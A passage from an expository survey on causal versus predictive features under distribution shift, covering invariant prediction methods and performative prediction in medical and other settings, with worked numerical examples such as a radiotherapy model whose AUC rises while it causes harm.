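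Some of Nastl and Hardt's classifications were probably wrong, so they also removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

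### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data of this kind. They also offer an explanation of why using all the features works. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for a given combination is the same in every domain. A model that comes close to it in one domain will then do so in the others.

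Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. They looked for *concept shift*, a change in how the features relate to the target. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features had almost none. In the income data, place of birth and race both counted as causal, but their relationship with income differed greatly between domains. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured confounders were at work. A model that can also use stable non-causal features should then outperform one limited to causal features.

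They also simulated data in which y = ax + s**b**·**r** + noise, where x is the causal feature and **r** is a list of non-causal ones. Both models were trained on data with s = 1. The model with all the features predicted better on new data with s = 1, and the causal model predicted better on data with s = −1. But if we read this formula as a structural equation, **r** is a cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism for y. The schools example shows the same thing without this difficulty, because S is an effect.

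Machlanski and colleagues criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before including them. But people who use a model often have no labelled data from the new domain, so they can't make that check in advance. If they do have data from several domains, they can pick stable features without asking which ones are causes. A third explanation for the concept shifts is that the effects themselves differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

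*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes prediction failures to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. The hospital records in the previous section show how this works. Half of the cases there were severe, and 50% of treated patients recovered. Suppose a second hospital treats patients by the same rules, but only 20% of its cases are severe. Its treated patients are then half mild and half severe, so their recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If neither hospital recorded severity, a model that learned to predict recovery from treatment at the first would underestimate treated patients' recovery rate at the second by 15 percentage points, although treatment is a cause of recovery and works equally well in both.

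A blood test that reflects severity would reduce this error, even though the test has no effect on recovery. If it identifies severity correctly 90% of the time, the predictions for treated patients would be off by about 4 points after a bad result and 10 points after a good one. Reddy and colleagues argue that non-causal features help because they stand in for unrecorded causes. They also prove that under such shifts, a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment, because the invariant ones aren't enough.

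Their later results fit the idea that the strictly causal sets leave out too much. *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation of the same work by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, compares the feature sets by accuracy in new domains. Boosted trees scored 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. An ordinary neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% with the same sets. Most of the disadvantage therefore comes from using the narrow set, since adding the features that are not even arguably causal made little difference.

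The size of the shift matters too. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that for a benchmark to be a reliable test of causal features, the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak, as when s falls below 0.38. In benchmarks where they reverse, models that do better in the training domain no longer tend to do better in the new one.

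Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, deliberately created such a shift. Their data are points in a windmill shape, where a variable A determines which blade a point is on and a variable B determines its distance from the centre. Normally B equals A, but an intervention sets B at random. They trained a neural network to predict A on 39,600 normal points and 400 intervened points. Its accuracy was 99.97% on normal points and 58.56% under the intervention, which is no better than always guessing the more common value of A. The curved blades make A hard to read from a point's position, so the network had relied on B. Giving the 400 points as much weight as the rest raised accuracy under the intervention to 68.65% but lowered it to 93.24% on normal points. Sreekumar and Boddeti got better results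 by also using their knowledge of the causal graph, which implies that the intervention makes A and B independent. They penalised the network when its internal representations of A and B were statistically dependent on each other in the intervened data.

### Learning which features are stable

In most applications, nobody knows the full list of causes, so several methods try to find stable relationships by comparing environments in the training data. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters and co-authors introduced in 2016, looks for sets of features whose relationship with the target is the same in every training environment, and keeps only the features common to all these sets. Under suitable assumptions, these features are direct causes of the target, but the method often returns none. Nastl and Hardt ran it on six tasks and got an answer for one.

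*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019, learns a transformation of the features, rather than a selection of them, for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. The method prompted much follow-up work, but it has well-known failures.

The training environments may not vary in the right way. If all the training schools have s = 1 and differ only in how much pupils practise, then (X + S)/2 is the best predictor in each of them, and nothing in the data shows that relying on S is risky. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives a similar example, where IRM ends up with the same model as ordinary training. Invariant causal prediction also fails there. It finds only one of the two causes, because only that variable differs between the training environments,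 and the resulting model's error has no upper bound once the other cause shifts.

A relationship can also look stable by coincidence. Suppose half of the training schools have s = 1 and half have s = 0.5. The best prediction of skill from extra lessons alone is then (2/3)S in both groups. Its mean squared error is 0.67 in the first group and 1.33 in the second, so the average is 1, the same as for X. IRM therefore does not favor the real cause, although (2/3)S would have an error of 6 at s = −1. Adding training schools with a third policy would reveal the coincidence.

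IRM has also done poorly in practice. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on image datasets and found none that systematically beat ordinary training. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, IRM reached 65.5% accuracy in new domains, and an ordinary neural network reached 80.9%. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM and four related methods on eight tasks, and none improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features.

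Some newer methods seek stable predictions without requiring the predictors to be causes of the outcome, Y. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses two training environments to minimise the worst-case error over new environments that differ from them in the same directions as they differ from each other, up to a chosen size. At size zero, this is ordinary regression. As the size grows, the solution approaches the causal one only if further conditions hold, for example that the average of Y given its causes stays the same. In one of the paper's simulations, the second environment shifts Y directly. This also shifts an effect of Y but not its cause, so the robust solution gives the cause a weight of 0.44 and the effect −0.92, whereas the true causal weights are 1 and 0.

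They tested the method by predicting one gene's activity from that of nine others in human cells, where researchers had intervened on individual genes. The training data included 11,485 cells without an intervention and 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes. The test covered 417 interventions that were not in the training data. Ordinary regression was more accurate for about 75% of them, though usually by a small margin. The robust method helped most here when data were scarce. With only 100 training cells from each environment, regression was more accurate for just 22.8% of the new interventions, and the robust method avoided some of regression's largest errors.

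Two other papers report gains on tabular data. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) describes a method that selects features whose prediction error is low on average and varies little between environments. *CAFE* (2026) presents a system that constructs new features using an approximate causal graph as a loose guide. Under artificial shifts that left the mechanisms intact, its drop in performance was a quarter to a third of the drop for the best correlation-based methods. On US census data, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. These results are compatible with those of Nastl and Hardt, because neither method restricts the model to known causes.

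### When a few new examples are available

The comparison changes if we have some labelled examples from the new conditions, because we can use them to choose between predictors. Kostin and colleagues study this with an example in which a disease has two causes and two symptoms. Each noise term has variance 1, and one of the symptoms shifts by an amount t in the new population. The mean squared errors there are

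- 1 for the two causes,
- 1/2 for the causes and the stable symptom, and
- 1/3 + t²/9 for all four features.

Using all four features is best for shifts up to about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes for shifts up to about 2.4. The best choice for larger shifts includes a symptom, so even here using only the causes is never best.

Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new examples needed to choose reliably between two predictors is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors. With fewer examples, no method can be sure of avoiding an extra error of about Δ. In the schools example, Δ is 2.5 at s = −1 but only about 0.1 at s = 0.3. By this rule, finding out that S has become misleading takes about 26 times as many examples at s = 0.3, although a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

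Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate feature sets. In simulations of the disease example with a moderate shift and four new data points, longer lists led to worse choices. With eight data points, the length of the list mattered much less. After a large shift, even a search through every possible set found the right one.

New examples can also update a model, and a causal model may need less updating. In the earlier walking survey, the second town had more walkers than the first, but the rates of good sleep among walkers and among non-walkers were the same as in the first. A model that runs from walking to sleep has to relearn only one number, the share of people who walk, while a model that runs from sleep to walking has to relearn all three of its numbers: the share of good sleepers, and the shares of good and bad sleepers who walk.

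Bengio and co-authors conjectured in 2020 that the true causal model always adapts fastest after conditions change, and proposed using adaptation speed to discover causal direction. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) showed that the conjecture is false in general. It compared two models of a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values, one running from cause to effect and the other from effect to cause. Both models start with a perfect fit to the original data and adjust their parameters slightly after each new observation. Their adaptation speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move, measured by the sum of their squared changes.

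Suppose a cause and its effect can each take K values. If an intervention changes the distribution of the cause, the causal model has to adjust only K parameters, while a model that runs from effect to cause has to adjust K² + K. When K is 20, that is 20 parameters against 420. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the old and new parameters is at least K times greater for the model that runs from effect to cause.

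If the intervention sets the effect at random, both models have to change many parameters, and either can adapt faster. In one set of simulations with original distributions drawn uniformly at random, the model that ran from effect to cause adapted faster. Its advantage was smaller than the causal model's advantage after interventions on the cause, so the causal model was still faster over an equal mix of the two kinds of intervention. With normally distributed variables, the causal model was slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models were equally fast after interventions on the effect.

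## Predictions that guide treatment decisions

Hospitals use forecasts to decide whom to treat, and treatment affects the outcome being forecast. This is *performative prediction*, where using a prediction changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. Using a model to guide treatment can therefore make future patients worse off, even if the model was accurate on past patients.

To see why, let T be 1 for patients who get a treatment and 0 for the others, and suppose that doctors treat a share π(x) of the patients with features x. If they choose among those patients at random, the probability of the outcome Y = 1 is

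P(Y = 1 | x) = π(x) P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1), x) + [1 − π(x)] P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0), x)

The interventional probabilities on the right describe how patients respond to treatment, and π(x) describes the treatment policy. A model trained on hospital records learns the left side, which mixes the two. When doctors start using the model to choose treatments, π(x) changes, and so does the probability that the model was trained to estimate.

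*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

### How a harmful model can appear to improve

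*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only patients with a good forecast, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for those who will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

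The following survival rates are invented for illustration, with 100 patients in each group:

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

When everyone got radiotherapy, 110 of the 200 patients (55%) survived. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 20 with fast ones survive, a total of 90 (45%).

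Hospitals often judge a model by its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of deceased patients who had the poor one.

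- **Old policy:** 70 of the 110 survivors had slow tumours, and 60 of the 90 patients who died had fast ones. The AUC is (0.64 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.65.
- **New policy:** 70 of the 90 survivors had slow tumours, and 80 of the 110 patients who died had fast ones. The AUC is (0.78 + 0.73)/2, or about 0.75.

Anyone monitoring the AUC would think that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died.

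Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, even if its forecasts don't come true in the everyday sense. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and 20% survived, but its ranking of the two groups became more accurate. By this definition, a model that helps patients can also be self-fulfilling.

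Their main result is that a model can be harmful and self-fulfilling at once, and they work out when this happens. They assume a single two-valued feature, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, a new policy of treating only one group, and no change in the mix of patients. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. The gap can widen because the group with the worse prospects does even worse, or because the other group does even better. What a change in the AUC means therefore depends on the two policies:

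| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good forecast | harm | benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good forecast | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | harm | benefit |

These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so an excellent score in a validation study doesn't guarantee that using the model will help. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. The table doesn't cover models with many features or settings where doctors treated only some patients before the model was introduced, though both are usual in practice.

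### What calibration can reveal

A model is *calibrated* if its forecasts match the observed frequencies, so that 40% of patients with a 40% forecast survive. The radiotherapy model loses its calibration when the hospital starts to use it. For each group, the change in survival is the change in the share of patients treated multiplied by the effect of treatment:

[π_new(x) − π_old(x)] × [P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1), x) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0), x)]

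For fast tumours, this is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every group, meaning that either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on its survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

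This conclusion holds only for the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the hospital had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours. Survival would have stayed at 55% and the forecasts would have remained calibrated, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the hospital's original aim.

A loss of calibration can also show whether outcomes got better or worse. Fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survive than the model predicted, which suggests harm. But this compares patients before and after deployment, so an unrelated change in care at the same time could produce the same pattern.

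### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

A forecast of death can help cause the death when doctors use it to decide whether to continue treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. The rule denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

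There is some evidence that doctors' own prognoses have this effect. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,431 patients at one US centre who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups of experts, 38 in all, estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% they all did. But 1% is a low threshold, and in 86% of cases every expert put the chance below 10%. The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates.

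Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, about two thirds had died or were severely disabled, including every patient with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days. That combination therefore seems to predict a poor outcome even when doctors don't withdraw treatment early. Single tests produced false alarms. The treating doctors saw the results, which could have influenced later care.

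*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from such records could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But Elmer and colleagues note that leaving out patients who died after withdrawal may make the remaining group unrepresentative, because doctors based the decision on the patients' condition. Giving those patients less weight has the same drawback to a lesser degree.

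### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose the model issues warnings for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 would develop low blood pressure. Treating the 100 patients prevents 40 of their 60 cases.

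| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Doctors act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop low blood pressure | 105 | 65 |
| Share of warnings that come true | 60% | 20% |
| Share of cases with a warning | 57% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Every measure of accuracy has fallen because the warnings work. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would then develop low blood pressure.

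The ambiguity makes real results hard to interpret. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, had an AUC of 0.63 at a large academic centre and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. The model may be poor, or doctors may have prevented sepsis by acting on its alerts, in which case these figures understate its accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance. A hospital that relied on this guidance could keep the harmful radiotherapy model and abandon the useful sepsis warning.

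### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

One remedy is to predict a patient's outcome both with and without the treatment. For fast tumours, the forecasts would be 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and for slow tumours, they would be 70% either way. Doctors could then see who benefits from radiotherapy. These forecasts also don't depend on how often doctors gave the treatment in the past.

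Adding treatment to the list of features does not achieve this. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model of heart disease and stroke risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes, the model gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes medication for high blood pressure and 8% if she doesn't. The medication is unlikely to cause the higher risk. People who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk, and the model leaves out that history. Training only on people who don't take the medication would give about the same 8%, because those people differ from the ones who do.

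Adding features that the treatment affects can make matters worse. In a study of 17 million UK adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers once the model adjusted for factors such as respiratory disease. Smoking can cause respiratory disease, so comparing people with the same respiratory health hides part of the harm. Policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

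Accurate forecasts therefore require either a randomised trial or enough information to adjust for confounding. Trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Observational records need to include why patients were treated and when treatment started and stopped. Even good records may lack a suitable comparison group. Before the radiotherapy model was introduced, every patient got the treatment, so the hospital's data could not show how long anyone would live without it.

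*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) studies how to estimate the effect of deploying a model when a randomised trial isn't possible. The method needs variables that account for the whole effect of deployment on the outcome, and these variables must be measured both with and without the model in use. If a model affects patients only by changing their treatment, a hospital could run a short pilot to see which treatments change, then use older records to estimate the effect on survival. This would not work for the radiotherapy model, because the older records contain no untreated patients.

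### Correcting the accuracy figures

If a hospital already uses a model, it can try to estimate how accurate the model's warnings would have been if nobody had acted on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) first shows how much acting on warnings can distort measured accuracy. The paper simulated doctors acting on alerts from a published model for hospital patients, which had an AUC of 0.86. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the apparent AUC fell to 0.24, although the model hadn't changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who had the bad outcome tended to have lower risk scores than those who didn't. This happens because treatment prevents the cases that the model detects, so the remaining ones are mostly those it missed.

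Their correction for the share of warnings that are right is

true share = observed share − (effect of the model on the rate of bad outcomes) / (share of patients with a warning)

In the sepsis illustration, cases fall from 105 to 65 per 1,000, so the model's effect is −0.04. Warnings go to 10% of patients. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60, which matches the figure before doctors acted on the warnings.

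The hospital can't observe how many cases there would have been without the model, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the model's effect from the treatment's effect. They multiply the average effect among treated patients by the share of patients treated, and compare the result before and after deployment. If nobody got the sepsis treatment before deployment, and afterward it lowers the risk by 40 percentage points for the 10% of patients who get it, the model's effect is −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04.

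The same calculation would show that the radiotherapy model does harm. Radiotherapy used to prevent 10 deaths per 100 patients. It now prevents none, because only patients with slow tumours receive it, so the model causes 10 more deaths per 100 patients. This number is more useful than a corrected AUC to a hospital deciding whether to keep a model.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and that the estimate of the treatment effect is free of unmeasured confounding. Nobody can test the second assumption. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, which can make a treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital estimated the sepsis treatment's effect as 30 points instead of 40, the corrected share would be 50% instead of 60%. The error is smaller when a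 model mostly changes who gets a treatment rather than how many people do, as when intensive care is already full.

### Randomising the forecasts

Randomisation avoids the need to measure confounders. Hospitals often begin by running a model without showing its output to doctors, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. This shows how accurate the model is on local patients, but not what happens when doctors act on its output. The radiotherapy model would be perfectly calibrated during silent deployment, so the hospital would have no warning that acting on its predictions harms patients.

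*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that researchers can run before training a model. They assign predictions to cases at random and check whether outcomes differ with the prediction assigned. If doctors at the cancer hospital received random forecasts and followed the new policy, 55% of patients with a good forecast would survive, compared with 45% of those with a poor one. Since the forecasts are random, the difference must come from how doctors respond to them.

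For a standard significance test, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. With rates of 55% and 45%, N is about 192. At that size, however, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. If the rates were only one percentage point apart, the formula would give about 19,200 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available cases.

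The researchers found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from an online clothing shop that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. An item's position, which stood in for the prediction, affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time.

In a hospital, this test would make doctors base decisions on false information. Some patients with fast-growing tumours would lose an effective treatment because of a random number. The test can also miss an effect if a forecast helps some patients and harms others by the same amount. Even if the test finds an effect, that doesn't show whether the real model would do good or harm.

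To answer that question, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or hospitals get access to the model and others don't. Comparing survival among all patients in the two groups would reveal the ten-point loss from the radiotherapy model, regardless of its AUC. Randomising whole hospitals also prevents doctors from applying what they learn from one patient's forecast to a patient in the comparison group. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

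A hospital can also keep withholding forecasts for a small random group of patients after deployment. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its forecasts, and provide data for updating it. Patients who received a forecast but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk.

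*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be unethical not to withhold forecasts from a group of patients. Withholding them disadvantages only that group, whereas a model updated without such a group may give inaccurate forecasts to everyone. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from withheld and inaccurate forecasts grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean only four times the harm.

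Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Refitting the score to data from women whose treatment it had guided could underestimate the risk, because many women with high scores would have taken aspirin. The score can instead be refitted to a group of women who were not given scores. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimate that the best size for this group is about 10,300, or 2.6%. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data, and a second method gives about 13,300. They advise making the group too large rather than too small, because the harm can grow faster when it is too small.

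## Retraining on data the model has changed

A model that becomes less accurate is usually retrained on recent data. If people have been acting on its predictions, the new data partly reflect the old model's influence, as did the records of women whose pre-eclampsia scores had guided their treatment. The retrained model changes the outcomes again, so the next round of data is different too. Repeated retraining may converge on one model or go on changing it indefinitely, and a model it converges on isn't necessarily the best available.

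When a bank charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, the extra cost makes them more likely to default. Some applicants may also change their finances to get a better score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes another way a model can affect its later training data. The bank sees repayments only for the loans it approved, so its next training set leaves out everyone the old model rejected.

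### The data as a function of the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents this feedback with a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the joint distribution of features and outcomes once that model is in use. Each D(θ) is an interventional distribution, because the bank sets θ from outside and the mechanisms by which applicants and loan officers respond to predictions then produce the data. To choose between models, the bank needs to know D(θ) for each one, but it has records only from the models it has used.

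The map stays fixed, so using the same model again a year later must give the same distribution. This excludes shifts from outside causes, such as a recession, and means that people respond only to the current model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, also cover "stateful" versions, in which the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model.

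Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or error, of model θ on a case z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that follow from using it:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which we judge them. This leads to two different standards for a good model:

- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on its own data gives the same model back.
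- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Here, we judge each rival on the data that the rival would produce.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. We can read the example as a story about a school. Let X be +1 for pupils who did well last year and −1 for the others, and let Y be 1 if a pupil passes this year's exam. The model forecasts a pass with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

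1/2 + μX + εθX

The number μ measures how much last year's results matter in themselves, and ε measures the feedback, which is positive if teachers expect more of pupils with good forecasts and this helps those pupils. In this example, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2, and the loss is squared error.

At first, the school has no model, which is equivalent to θ = 0, and 70% of the stronger pupils and 30% of the weaker ones pass. Someone who ignores feedback fits these data with θ = 0.2. But once teachers see the forecasts, the pass rates move to 74% and 26%.

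With any model θ in use, the pass rates are 1/2 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ), so the model that best fits the new data has

θ_new = 0.2 + 0.2θ

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on. These values converge to θ = 0.25, the solution of θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ. At that point the forecasts are 75% and 25%, which match the pass rates. In general, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimum, write q = μ + εθ, so that the true probabilities are 1/2 ± q. The average squared error has two parts. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability p would have an error of p(1 − p), which here equals 1/4 − q². A wrong forecast adds the square of its distance from the truth, (q − θ)². Therefore

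PR(θ) = 1/4 − q² + (q − θ)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

| Model | Forecasts | Pass rates | Error from chance | Error from wrong forecasts | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback, θ = 0.2 | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

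The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by almost seven percentage points, but the stable model's are exactly right. The optimal model still has the lower total error because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups further apart, which makes the results easier to predict. Fewer of the weaker pupils pass as a result, 23% instead of 25%.

The same thing can happen when feedback works against the forecasts. Suppose teachers move their attention from pupils with good forecasts to pupils with poor ones, so that ε = −0.5. The stable point is now 0.2/1.5 = 0.13, and about 37% of the weaker pupils pass, as forecast. The optimum is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which gives these pupils a forecast of 40% but a pass rate of 35%. Because the optimal model overstates their chances, they get less help. This lowers the model's error, since help makes results less predictable. The model is optimal only for the chosen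 loss, so a school that wants more pupils to pass needs a loss that counts passes.

### When retraining settles down

In the first version of the school example, each round of retraining brings the model five times closer to the stable point. The distances are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general if the feedback is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where

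- ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit,
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Under this condition there is exactly one stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The result assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, retraining gets close to the stable point and stays near it.

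Retraining can fail if a small change in the model has a large effect. For example, a navigation app might forecast the probability that a road will be jammed. If the forecast is 1/2 or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, they all take the road and it jams. After a clear day, retraining gives a forecast of 0, which causes a jam. After the jam, it gives a forecast of 1, which clears the road. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable point exists. The optimum is a constant forecast of 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4 every day.

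Even very weak feedback can keep retraining from settling if the loss is a straight line in the model's parameter. Such a loss is lowest at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny shift in the data can tilt the line so that the other end is lowest. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is, although 0 is a stable point.

If the loss does curve upwards, the stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So when feedback is weak, retraining ends close to the optimum. Reaching the optimum itself is harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that we can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check whether it is optimal, we need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

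### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The traffic example resembles an old argument against forecasting in the social sciences. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes respond to them abruptly.

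His method allows random forecasts. Suppose the navigation app announces a 49% chance of a jam on half of all days, chosen at random, and 50% on the others. The road jams on the 49% days and stays clear on the 50% days, so it jams on half of all days. The forecasts are calibrated if we count 49% and 50% as the same forecast.

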